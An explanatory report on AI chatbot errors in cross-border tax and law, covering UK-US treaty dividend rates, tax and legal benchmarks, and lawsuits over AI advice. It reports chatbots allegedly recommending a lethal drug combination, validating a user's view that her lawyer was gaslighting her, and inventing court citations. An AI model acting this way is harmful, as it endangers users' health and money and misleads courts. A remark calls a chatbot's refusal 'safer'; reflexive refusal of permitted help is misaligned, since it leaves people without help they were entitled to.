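Suppose a US company pays a $100,000 dividend to a shareholder in the UK. At the usual 30% rate, the company would withhold $30,000 in tax. The *2001 UK-USA Double Taxation Convention as amended by the 2002 protocol* caps the tax at lower rates that depend on who owns the shares.

| Shareholder in the UK | Highest US rate | Tax on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone without a valid treaty claim | 30% | $30,000 |
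| An individual, or a company with less than 10% of the votes | 15% | $15,000 |
| A company with at least 10% of the votes | 5% | $5,000 |
| A company that has held at least 80% of the votes for 12 months and passes a further test | 0% | $0 |
| A pension scheme, unless the dividend comes from a business it carries on | 0% | $0 |

*US tax on a dividend from an ordinary US company.*

The 12 months for the zero rate must end on the day the US company declares the dividend. A UK company that bought its US subsidiary nine months earlier would owe $5,000, but might owe nothing if the subsidiary waited another three months to declare the dividend. The further test requires the UK company either to have held its 80% since before October 1998 or to meet certain conditions in the treaty's "limitation on benefits" article. That article is meant to stop outsiders from routing income through a UK company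 just to use the treaty.

Some genuine UK companies fail it too. The British professional journal Taxation (2002) warned that certain companies owned by UK residents would not qualify and could be taxed at the full 30%. A chatbot given only the fact that a UK company owns all of a US subsidiary therefore cannot determine whether the rate is 0%, 5% or 30%.

A larger holding can even raise the rate. A UK company with 4% of the listed shares of a US real-estate investment trust, a type of property fund, can pay 15%. If it holds 15% of the shares, the treaty sets no limit and the 30% rate applies.

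Suppose a chatbot tells an individual shareholder that the treaty exempts dividends from US tax. The claim sounds plausible because the treaty exempts most interest and royalties, and its article on dividends contains an exemption, though not for individuals. The shareholder claims a 0% rate on the US form, and the payer accepts it and pays the full $100,000. The US tax authority, the IRS, can later demand the unpaid $15,000, with interest.

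The UK taxes the same dividend but gives credit for the US tax that the treaty allows. If the UK tax before credit is $35,000, the shareholder should pay $15,000 to the United States and $20,000 to the UK. Someone who believed in the exemption would pay the whole $35,000 to the UK and still owe the United States $15,000. If the shareholder instead failed to claim the treaty rate, the payer would withhold $30,000, but the UK would give credit for only $15,000 of it. In both cases the shareholder will have paid $50,000 instead of $35,000 until the mistake is corrected.

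A UK company usually pays no UK tax on a dividend from a US company, so it has no UK tax bill to set the US tax against. If it planned on a US rate of 0% and the correct rate is 5%, it permanently loses $5,000 on a $100,000 dividend.

### Residence, citizenship and dates

The treaty rate also depends on where the shareholder is resident, which may be unclear. Someone who divides the year between London and New York can be resident in both the UK and the US under each country's domestic law. The treaty then applies a series of tie-breaker tests, starting with where the person has a permanent home. If they have one in both countries, the next test is where their personal and economic ties are closer. The remaining tests are where they usually live and then their nationality. If none of these settles the matter, the two tax authorities try to agree.

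These tests for individuals do not apply to companies that are resident in both countries. The authorities must agree on where the company is resident, and without an agreement it loses most of the treaty's benefits. A chatbot that applied the tests to a company would give a precise answer to a question that only the authorities can settle.

The answer also depends on citizenship, because the treaty lets the United States tax its own citizens largely as if the treaty did not exist. An American living permanently in London therefore cannot rely on the 15% limit, although other articles may relieve her of double taxation. A chatbot that did not ask about citizenship would give her the same answer it would give her British neighbour.

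The two countries also use different tax years. The UK year starts on 6 April and the US year for individuals on 1 January, so a dividend paid in February 2026 belongs to the UK's 2025–26 year and the US's 2026 year. An individual normally has to give the payer Form W-8BEN to get the treaty rate, while a company uses Form W-8BEN-E.

A complete answer therefore has at least eight parts: US law, UK law, residence, the treaty article, any later amendments, the conditions for relief, the tax year and the form. If a model got each part right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only 66% of the time.

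### Treaties that change or end

An AI model may have learned from an older version of a treaty. When the UK and the United States signed their current tax treaty, Taxation (2001) noted that it was the first between them to exempt any company's dividends from tax in the paying company's country. Text about the earlier treaties therefore supports a different answer about how a wholly owned subsidiary's dividends are taxed.

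Countries sometimes amend a treaty with a protocol, a separate agreement that changes particular articles. Around a hundred countries have also joined the multilateral instrument, which changes many treaties at once without rewriting any of them. The UK government publishes combined versions, such as the *Synthesised text of the multilateral instrument* for the 1967 treaty with Luxembourg. The Luxembourg text gives different starting dates for different taxes. In the UK, for example, the changes applied to corporation tax from 1 April 2020 and to income tax from 6 April 2020.

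Even that combined version is out of date, because the UK and Luxembourg replaced the 1967 treaty with one signed in 2022. The United States never joined the multilateral instrument, so a chatbot that applied it to the UK–US dividend would also be wrong.

A treaty can also end. The United States told Hungary on 8 July 2022 that it was terminating their 1979 tax treaty. According to the IRS's *Announcement 2024-5* (2024), the termination took effect on 8 January 2023, but the treaty continued to limit withholding tax on payments made before 1 January 2024. On that date, the highest US rate on dividends to Hungarian residents rose from 15% to 30%, according to *U.S.A.: Termination of Double Taxation Treaty with Hungary* (2023), a notice from Clearstream, a company that settles securities trades.

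For other taxes, the treaty stopped applying to tax periods that began on or after 1 January 2024. A company whose tax year began in October 2023 could still use the treaty for those taxes until September 2024, even though it was already paying the full withholding tax.

A chatbot might still give the old 15% rate, since more than four decades of documents describe the treaty as in force. It might also date the rate change to January 2023, and so overstate the tax on a dividend paid that summer. Or it might cite a newer treaty that was meant to replace the 1979 one but never took effect. PwC's *US Treasury gives notice to terminate the US-Hungary income tax treaty* explains that the two governments agreed on it in 2010, but the US Senate had not ratified it. How often current models make these mistakes is unknown.

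### Assigning a rule to the right country

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large test of whether models keep different countries' laws apart, though it contains no tax questions. Its 6,149 questions cover contract, consumer, criminal, family and employment law in China, California and Germany, where the same facts can lead to different results. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may need a guardian's approval in China or Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

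The researchers set three tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about one jurisdiction. In the second, it answered a multiple-choice question in which one option gave the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the third, it had to match each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a list.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Choose the right set of three | Match all three | Individual matches correct |
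|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 88% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 62% |

*Results from Yang and colleagues. The last column averages their figures for the three jurisdictions.*

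Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can have learned each jurisdiction's law and still assign a conclusion to the wrong jurisdiction. That would be a serious problem for cross-border tax, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the scores.

The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all answered the same way, so near-perfect scores on the first two tasks are less impressive than they look. This selection also makes the matching scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hard to explain, because their immediate predecessors had agreed on the answers.

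GPT-5.6's errors also follow an odd pattern. On questions where it failed to match all three jurisdictions, it got only about 8% of the individual matches right. A model that confused Chinese and German law would normally still get California right. Llama 3.3 70B, which is much older and weaker, had more correct matches overall. Trouble with the required answer format would explain these results better than ignorance of the law, although the paper reports no such trouble. Claude Opus 4.8's result is probably a better guide to what recent models can do, and that model still failed to match all three conclusions on about one question in eight.

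Models were much worse at naming the legal sources for their answers than at answering correctly. For questions about one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 was almost always right, but its citations scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary sources. A treaty answer with the same fault would give the correct tax rate but cite the wrong article.

Answering a treaty question requires working out how one country's tax affects the other's, as well as matching each conclusion to the right country. For example, the US tax on a dividend reduces the UK tax because the UK gives credit for it, whereas California's contract law does not change the result in Germany. A model could therefore state each country's tax law correctly and still get the total tax wrong.

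### German exams and Chinese tax work

Two recent benchmarks test tax knowledge within a single country. Both used older models, so they are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how often current chatbots fail.

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on SteuerEx, a set of 115 questions from tax law exams at a German university. Experts' model answers listed the legal statements that earned marks, and an AI judge gave full or partial credit for each one. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 39% of the 1,035.5 available marks. The researchers' own model, trained on German tax material, scored 28%, GPT-4o-mini 22% and Llama 3 8B 8%.

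The marking penalised missing steps and missing references to the law as well as wrong conclusions, so a short answer with the right result could lose most of its marks. A score of 39% therefore does not mean that 61% of the model's conclusions were wrong. Wind and colleagues did not test the leading models of 2026, and none of the exam's six subject areas was international tax. But German tax law poses one of the same difficulties as tax treaties, because the result often depends on several provisions that refer to one another.

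*TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models released between November 2022 and March 2025 on about 7,300 Chinese tax tasks. The tasks ranged from reciting tax law to calculating a company's tax bill and planning how to reduce it. The best model overall, Baidu's ERNIE-3.5, scored 0.67 out of 1 on tasks that required it to write text, but only 0.17 on calculation and planning. Showing it a worked example first raised its calculation and planning score to 0.21.

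The two scores are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues graded most of the written answers by their similarity to a reference text, so a fluent answer with a false figure could still score well. In the calculation tasks, the number had to match exactly, and replies were limited to 200 tokens, which left little room for working. Current models that reason at length before answering would probably do better. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a convincing explanation of a tax rule as evidence that the final amount is correct.

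### Tax returns and personal questions

Tests of consumer chatbots in 2026 found a similar gap between stating rules and applying them. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from March, describes a test of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on eight fictional US tax returns from training materials by TaxSlayer, a tax-filing service. The chatbots missed the correct refund or tax bill by more than $2,000 on average, and made some mistakes even when they had every form they needed.

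The article does not name the versions or give the number of correct returns, and a few very large errors could account for much of the average. The most advanced models did better when the reporters sorted the information by the form it belonged to. The chatbots also answered simple tax questions well. In one case Claude identified a missing form, downloaded it and calculated the right refund.

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* reports a test by the personal finance company NerdWallet. Three people each asked the standard versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity seven questions, for a total of 63 conversations. The chatbots got nearly everything right on three questions from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals.

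The chatbots did worse on the other four questions, which were open-ended. The testers revealed personal details only when a chatbot asked for them. One answer misstated the standard deduction, the amount most filers can subtract from their income, by nearly $3,000. Another suggested an electric-car tax credit that had already ended.

One of NerdWallet's fictional filers had ties to two states, much as a cross-border taxpayer has ties to two countries. He was a 19-year-old student who lived on campus in Massachusetts, while his family and summer job were in New York. In one conversation, a chatbot confused the state where he studied with the state where he worked. The testers also suspected that a chatbot had used the location of their internet connection to decide where they should file. Several answers named the wrong state. The test's 63 conversations are too few to give a reliable error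 rate, but they show that chatbots can get a taxpayer's location wrong even within one country. Woock thinks that tax software or an accountant would catch most such errors before filing, but a foreign shareholder who only has to fill in a withholding form may have neither.

Chatbots that reason before answering also made errors about recent changes in the law. The blog The Finance Buff asked the free versions of four chatbots to calculate the 2026 tax for an invented filer who had given $1,500 to charity. The correct tax was $1,640. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 all answered $1,910, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini answered $325. The models missed a new rule that lets people deduct some donations without itemising (listing each deductible expense). Because three of the chatbots gave the same wrong figure, comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

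### The UK government's chatbot

GOV.UK Chat, which the UK government launched in May 2026, answers only from government guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to visas. The accuracy of its answers rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the latest version, which uses Claude models, answers 88% of the questions it is meant to cover. If the 90% refers only to questions it answered, then out of 100 questions it is meant to cover, it would answer about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question.

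The GOV.UK chatbot may be less accurate on tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a charity initiative that helps people who cannot afford tax advice, asked it a series of common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the results suggest an accuracy below 90%, but it gives no exact figure and says the sample was much smaller than the government's.

Its examples are more informative. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that the usual threshold is £10,000 and that other circumstances could still require one. But it also said that giving a house to a sister would not give rise to capital gains tax. UK law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner had bought the house for £200,000 and it was now worth £300,000, they could owe tax on a £100,000 gain despite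 receiving no money.

Another answer could be wrong if the user had other income. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they would have to repay their winter fuel payment, which people with taxable income above £35,000 must do. The chatbot answered "No" and only later suggested checking total income. A pensioner with another £3,000 a year in rent from a flat in Spain would be over the limit, but might never mention the flat if they read only the first line of the answer.

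Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) cites a Times report that the tax expert Dan Neidle had also received misleading answers, on capital gains tax and on who qualifies for tax-free childcare. When Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot declined to answer, which was less helpful but safer than a guess.

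None of these tests covered treaties, and the chatbot is a poor choice for treaty questions because of its sources. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) and ICAEW's *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* both point out that it does not use the detailed manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority. One of those manuals contains HMRC's summary of the conditions for the zero rate on US dividends, on page *DT19852*.

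### A new tax strategy, and some that could not work

Models have also shown considerable skill in tax law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview devised what appears to be an entirely new way to reduce US tax. The researchers wanted to help tax authorities find loopholes before taxpayers use them. They reconstructed 36 known strategies, nine of them international, and spent at least nine hours of expert time on each. They then gave models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the strategy.

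The new strategy uses a common trust fund, an investment pool that passes its gains and losses to its members. The fund buys two investments linked so that when one loses money, the other gains the same amount. If the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing investment at a loss of $100,000, the taxpayer receives $90,000 of that loss. The other members then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%, and the fund sells the winning investment. Only $10,000 of the gain goes to the taxpayer, who can now deduct $80,000 more in losses than they report in gains. Because both sales take place in the same tax year, the strategy avoids a rule meant to stop people from using such pairs to create losses.

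Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of the strategy. Their tax expert judged that it would work under the laws provided. This is good evidence that a model can combine tax rules in ways that specialists have not published, but the strategy was one of the model's best results. The expert gave the top grade to 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and to seven of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

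Another part of the study is more relevant to someone checking whether a treaty claim is valid. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it could no longer work, then asked models whether it was at least potentially viable. The right answer was always no. Among the newer models, OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the altered strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The older Llama 3.3 70B accepted 31.

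When the researchers asked the stricter question of whether each strategy was correct, o3, Gemini and Claude rejected all 36. That result is weak evidence of their skill, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until these models rejected the strategies. In earlier drafts, the models had often assumed helpful facts that nobody had given them. In the same way, a model might assume that the UK company that bought its US subsidiary nine months ago has held the shares for a full year, and so answer that its dividend is free of US tax.

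## What harm has followed from wrong answers, and who bore the loss?

In the known cases, the person who relied on a wrong AI answer has usually borne the loss. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they attribute to ChatGPT's advice on drugs and medicines, and an insurer has sued it over a claim that had already been settled. These lawsuits are recent, and none is known to have led to a ruling on whether the company must pay.

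Reports of harm often mix cases where a person acts on wrong advice, for example by combining two drugs or leaving income off a tax return, with cases where someone cites an invented decision in court. Invented citations are much better documented, because a judge looks them up and describes the problem in a public ruling. But they are weaker evidence of harm, since the person who filed them would often have lost anyway.

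### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. A year later, his parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects (ABA Journal, *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*). They say that this combination, together with alcohol, killed him (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026).

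Xanax, alcohol and opioids can each slow a person's breathing, and together they can stop it. The danger is well known, and US labels for sedatives like Xanax carry the most serious type of warning against combining them with opioids. A shortage of training text therefore probably doesn't explain the alleged advice.

The parents blame the product's design instead. They say ChatGPT at first refused to advise their son on drug use and warned him of the risks, but began to answer after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. They also allege that it stored details of his drug use and used them to personalise its suggestions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among others. The parents want damages and an order requiring OpenAI to pause its healthcare products.

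OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It replied that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI did not say in that statement whether the advice caused the death.

The overdose is not in doubt, but the parents still have to prove what ChatGPT told their son, that the product was defective or OpenAI careless, and that the advice contributed to his death. Their complaint cites a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. The law does not remove the parents' need to prove causation.

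The Tech Justice Law Project, which helps represent the parents, lists the case as active but last updated its listing on the day they filed. Its *Case Update* reports that several other suits over GPT-4o are proceeding together in the same San Francisco court. It is unclear whether the Nelson case has joined them. Those suits are also at an early stage. A judge approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

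### Other injuries after AI advice

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a second lawsuit over a death, which the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy filed against OpenAI in California in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result. Coming off such a medicine too quickly can cause severe seizures, so doctors plan and supervise the reduction.

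In July, a Florida pastor sued the company, alleging that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). No court is known to have tested the allegations in either suit.

The best-known medical report of poisoning after AI advice came from doctors at the University of Washington in August 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which is not a current medicine in most countries. He bought it online and used it for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later had hallucinations. The doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, and he recovered after about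 three weeks in hospital.

Doctors confirmed that poisoning, so the injury is better established than those in the lawsuits. ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received an answer that was true for cleaning and applied it to food, in which case the dangerous error was the missing warning.

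### Who is liable for advice about medicines?

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, a drug manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by giving adequate warnings to the doctor who prescribes the drug. The doctor, who knows the patient, must then explain the risks that matter, and can face a malpractice claim for failing to do so. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that how the rule applies to AI depends on whether a doctor is involved.

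Suppose the software in a doctor's records system wrongly reports that verapamil and Paxlovid do not interact. The doctor prescribes Paxlovid to a patient who takes verapamil, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. The patient's main claim is against the doctor, who should have exercised independent judgement. The software's developer may be able to use the learned intermediary doctrine to defend against the claim that it failed to warn the patient. Some legal scholars doubt that this is fair when the doctor cannot see how the software reached its conclusion.

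If the patient instead asks a chatbot directly and takes both medicines on its advice, no doctor is involved and the reason for the shield disappears. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the patient could bring a claim against the AI company, but that the legal basis for it is unsettled. A court might treat the chatbot as a defective product or ask whether the company was careless.

One federal court has moved towards the product approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, it held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim of defective design, despite the company's disclaimers. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a higher court could review it.

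Etkin and Joralemon also argue that doctors may become liable for advice they neither gave nor knew about. In malpractice cases, courts compare a doctor's conduct with what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done. US accreditation standards require clinicians to ask which medicines, supplements and herbal remedies a patient takes, but they do not fully cover a medicine that the patient has stopped, or is thinking of taking, because of a chatbot. If a patient stops taking apixaban after a needless AI warning and then has a stroke, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have asked about AI advice.

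Doctors have reason to ask patients whether they use AI, because the question is easy to ask and patients may not volunteer the information. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, although 30% believed that most of their patients used it. Research on herbal and similar remedies found that patients mention them to doctors only about a third of the time, often because nobody asks.

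The duty remains a proposal, though. Etkin and Joralemon cite no decision that imposes it. A patient who conceals AI use when asked would weaken their claim against the doctor. Etkin and Joralemon also note that as AI tools improve, a doctor might be accused of malpractice for failing to consult one.

### The insurance claim that came back

The leading lawsuit about AI and a contract concerns a settlement agreement. Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits from a US insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, until it stopped paying in 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 they settled. She accepted a payment, released the insurer from all claims connected with her policy and agreed to end the lawsuit permanently.

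A year later, she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that the release and the dismissal made this impossible. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says ChatGPT drafted the motion.

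In February 2025 the court refused to undo the settlement, holding that it was valid and that second thoughts were no reason to set it aside. Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to another lawsuit. The insurer attributes almost 90 papers in the two cases to ChatGPT. It says responding cost about $300,000, and it wants OpenAI to repay that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages.

The settlement and the court's refusal are on record. ChatGPT's role has so far only been alleged, although Dela Torre has described it in court papers as a tool for people like her who have no lawyer. Much of the insurer's evidence about who wrote the papers concerns style, including the layout and a "scales of justice" icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers.

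One of the filings also cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a South Carolina federal court. Nippon Life found no such decision at that citation, but when it asked ChatGPT about the case, the chatbot gave the same citation and a summary. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about arbitration. The invented case therefore looks like a distorted version of the real one, which would make it harder for a non-lawyer to detect.

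If the insurer's account is accurate, the costliest answer was about the tone of a lawyer's letter, not a contract clause. The lawyer had correctly explained what the contract meant, but ChatGPT's assessment of his tone led his client to discard the legal advice in the letter.

### Can a chatbot induce someone to break a contract?

Nippon Life's main claim is that OpenAI interfered with the settlement. Under Illinois law, the insurer must show that a valid contract existed, that OpenAI knew of it and intentionally and without justification induced Dela Torre to break it, that she did so as a result, and that the insurer lost money. Knowledge and intent are the most disputed points. The insurer also accuses OpenAI of helping Dela Torre misuse the courts and of practising law without a licence.

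Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes both sides' arguments. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice. It argues that software that predicts word sequences cannot have the knowledge or intent the law requires. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is the company, not the chatbot. It says OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and knew of the conversations through its monitoring.

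OpenAI praises ChatGPT's legal work while describing it as a mere predictor of words. These positions are compatible, since a calculator is useful to an accountant without intending anything, but Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways. The harder question for OpenAI is whether a company can escape responsibility for advice by delivering it through software.

By the insurer's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she began using ChatGPT for legal help on about 7 January. OpenAI can therefore argue that she had already decided to reopen the dispute. The insurer can answer that, even if she had, ChatGPT enabled her to file dozens of motions without a lawyer.

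The claim about unlicensed practice has its own difficulty because the insurer relied on a law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that the insurer did not use a later Illinois law, from 1917, which bans corporations from providing legal services and fits OpenAI well. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it.

### An airline bound by its chatbot's answer

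A small Canadian case arose after Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's terms. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a family funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the discount within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused his application because another page of its website said it did not give the discount after travel.

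In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal ruled that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another.

Moffatt's conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision includes no explanation of how the airline's chatbot worked, so the error may not have been a language model's hallucination. The reasoning would apply equally to a newer system, but it might not help someone who asked an independent chatbot about Air Canada's fares, because the airline would not have made the statement.

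### Why contract losses stay out of sight

Few public cases describe a company that lost money because AI misread a clause. The evidence on errors suggests that such losses occur, but they would be hard to detect. A wrong answer about a liability cap does no damage until something goes wrong, perhaps years after signature. By then, the people who used the AI tool may have left and the conversation may be gone.

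Even a large loss can go unnoticed. The software customer that was owed $2 million, but settled for $120,000 because it believed the chatbot's summary, would probably think it had recovered everything the contract allowed. If it discovered the mistake, it would have reasons to keep quiet. Companies settle many disputes confidentially or take them to private arbitration, and a business rarely wants to admit publicly that it signed a contract without reading it properly.

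Court records mainly show what lawyers and litigants did with AI after a dispute had begun. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of US filings by people without lawyers. That figure does not measure how often AI drafting went wrong.

### Two Romanian taxpayers and their foreign income

The clearest accounts of cross-border tax losses after AI use come from Romania, but they give little detail. *„Contabilul” ChatGPT* (Zamfir, 2026) reports two cases described by Think People, a consultancy that sells tax advice, but does not identify the taxpayers or the chatbot, or quote the exact questions.

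The first taxpayer traded through a foreign broker and, relying on an AI answer, assumed that the broker had withheld the tax. Brokers not resident in Romania do not withhold Romanian tax, so he should have declared the income himself. He found out four or five years later, when the tax authority sent him an assessment with interest and penalties of 55%. That percentage probably applies to the unpaid tax, in which case a bill of €2,000 would have grown to €3,100.

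The account's timeline is doubtful because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than four years before the article appeared. Either the consultancy counted from the year of the trades and the taxpayer consulted AI later, or some detail in the account is wrong.

The second taxpayer received dividends from Ireland, which had withheld 25%. He later learned that Romania would give credit for only 3%, the limit in the treaty between the two countries. Suppose the dividend was €10,000 and Romania's own tax on it was 10%. Ireland would have kept €2,500, and Romania would credit €300 against its €1,000 tax and collect the remaining €700. The taxpayer would have paid €3,200 in total, and could recover the €2,200 withheld above the treaty limit only from Ireland, if at all.

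Zamfir says both people had turned to AI, but the consultancy's description of the Irish case does not include what the AI said. A chatbot could make this mistake by applying each country's rule separately and overlooking the treaty, but taxpayers were making it long before chatbots existed.

The OECD lists the cases in its database of AI incidents. Its AI-written entry, *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice*, states that chatbots misled both people and that both incurred significant penalties and interest, which is more than Zamfir's article supports. Another AI-written OECD entry, *Romanian Tax Authority's Use of AI in Dispute Resolutions* (2026), reports that the country's tax authority has used AI arguments with fabricated legal references against taxpayers. The summary alone is weak evidence for such a serious problem.

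### Invented cases in tax disputes

The British and American tax cases are far better documented, but they concern arguments made in court after the tax problem arose. Felicity Harber sold a property and failed to tell HMRC that she owed £16,326 in capital gains tax. HMRC charged her a penalty of £3,265, or 20% of the tax. She appealed and gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers like her had supposedly won.

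None of the nine decisions Harber cited existed. The Law Gazette reports that six of the summaries used the American spelling "favor", and that one resembled a real case from 2018 in which the taxpayer, Richard Baker, had lost. Harber said that the list came from a friend in a solicitor's office, and the tribunal accepted that she had not known the decisions were invented. It dismissed her appeal in 2023, and the judge said the result would have been the same without them. The AI therefore did not cause Harber's penalty, but the tribunal and HMRC lost time because they had to search for the decisions.

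AI answers can also mislead by citing real decisions that don't support the argument. Bodrul Zzaman used AI to help write his appeal against a charge that claws back child benefit from people with higher incomes. Cattell (2026) explains in *AI at the tax tribunal* that the four decisions he cited were genuine, but none supported the point he used it for. One held that retrospective laws can be lawful, when he was arguing that such a law was unfair. Checking only that each case existed would not have caught these errors.

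In a 2026 case, a written argument prepared by Gary Elden's accountants contained similar errors, with inaccurate summaries of five decisions. The tribunal concluded that AI had produced the summaries and that nobody had checked them carefully enough. It called this professional incompetence by any regulated person or firm involved. Elden kept his right to appeal, but had to supply the full judgments and a signed statement about who had checked the new argument.

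UK tribunals have been more lenient with people who represent themselves. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the first level, did not consider Marc Gunnarsson highly culpable for citing non-existent cases, because he had no legal training. Cattell notes that the tribunal also warned it could, in an appropriate case, impose sanctions for misuse of AI.

The US Tax Court had more reason to criticize the brief in *Clinco* (2026), because a lawyer had written it. The IRS had found that Peter Clinco's restaurant in Los Angeles under-reported its 2015 receipts by more than $2.2 million. His lawyer argued that the IRS notice was invalid because nobody had signed it by hand, and cited four cases. The judge said AI had probably invented three of them. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* reports that the IRS pointed out the errors, but the lawyer did not correct them and later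 repeated one.

Clinco lost, and the judge warned that fictitious cases invite sanctions but imposed none. As in Harber's case, there is no sign that the invented cases changed the tax bill, which resulted from the bank records. By contrast, the defendant in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York business dispute, lost because its lawyer repeatedly filed false AI citations without checking them. In February 2026, the court entered judgment against the defendant and allowed the other side to seek its legal fees.

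### Reasonable cause and reasonable excuse

A taxpayer who makes a mistake normally owes the unpaid tax plus interest, whoever gave the wrong advice. The source of the advice matters mainly for the penalty. In the United States, a common penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, but the IRS can waive it if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause" and acted in good faith.

Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, explains that this test depends on what the taxpayer did, not on the strength of the legal argument. The taxpayer's effort to report the right amount counts most. If a business pays someone $300,000 but sends a form that shows $285,000, copying the lower figure onto a tax return might be reasonable. If the form showed $300, it would be hard for the taxpayer to claim they hadn't noticed the error.

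Relying on a professional is a standard way to show reasonable cause. US courts often apply a three-part test from a 2000 Tax Court decision, *Neonatology Associates*. The adviser must have been competent, the taxpayer must have supplied complete and accurate information, and the taxpayer must have relied on the advice in good faith.

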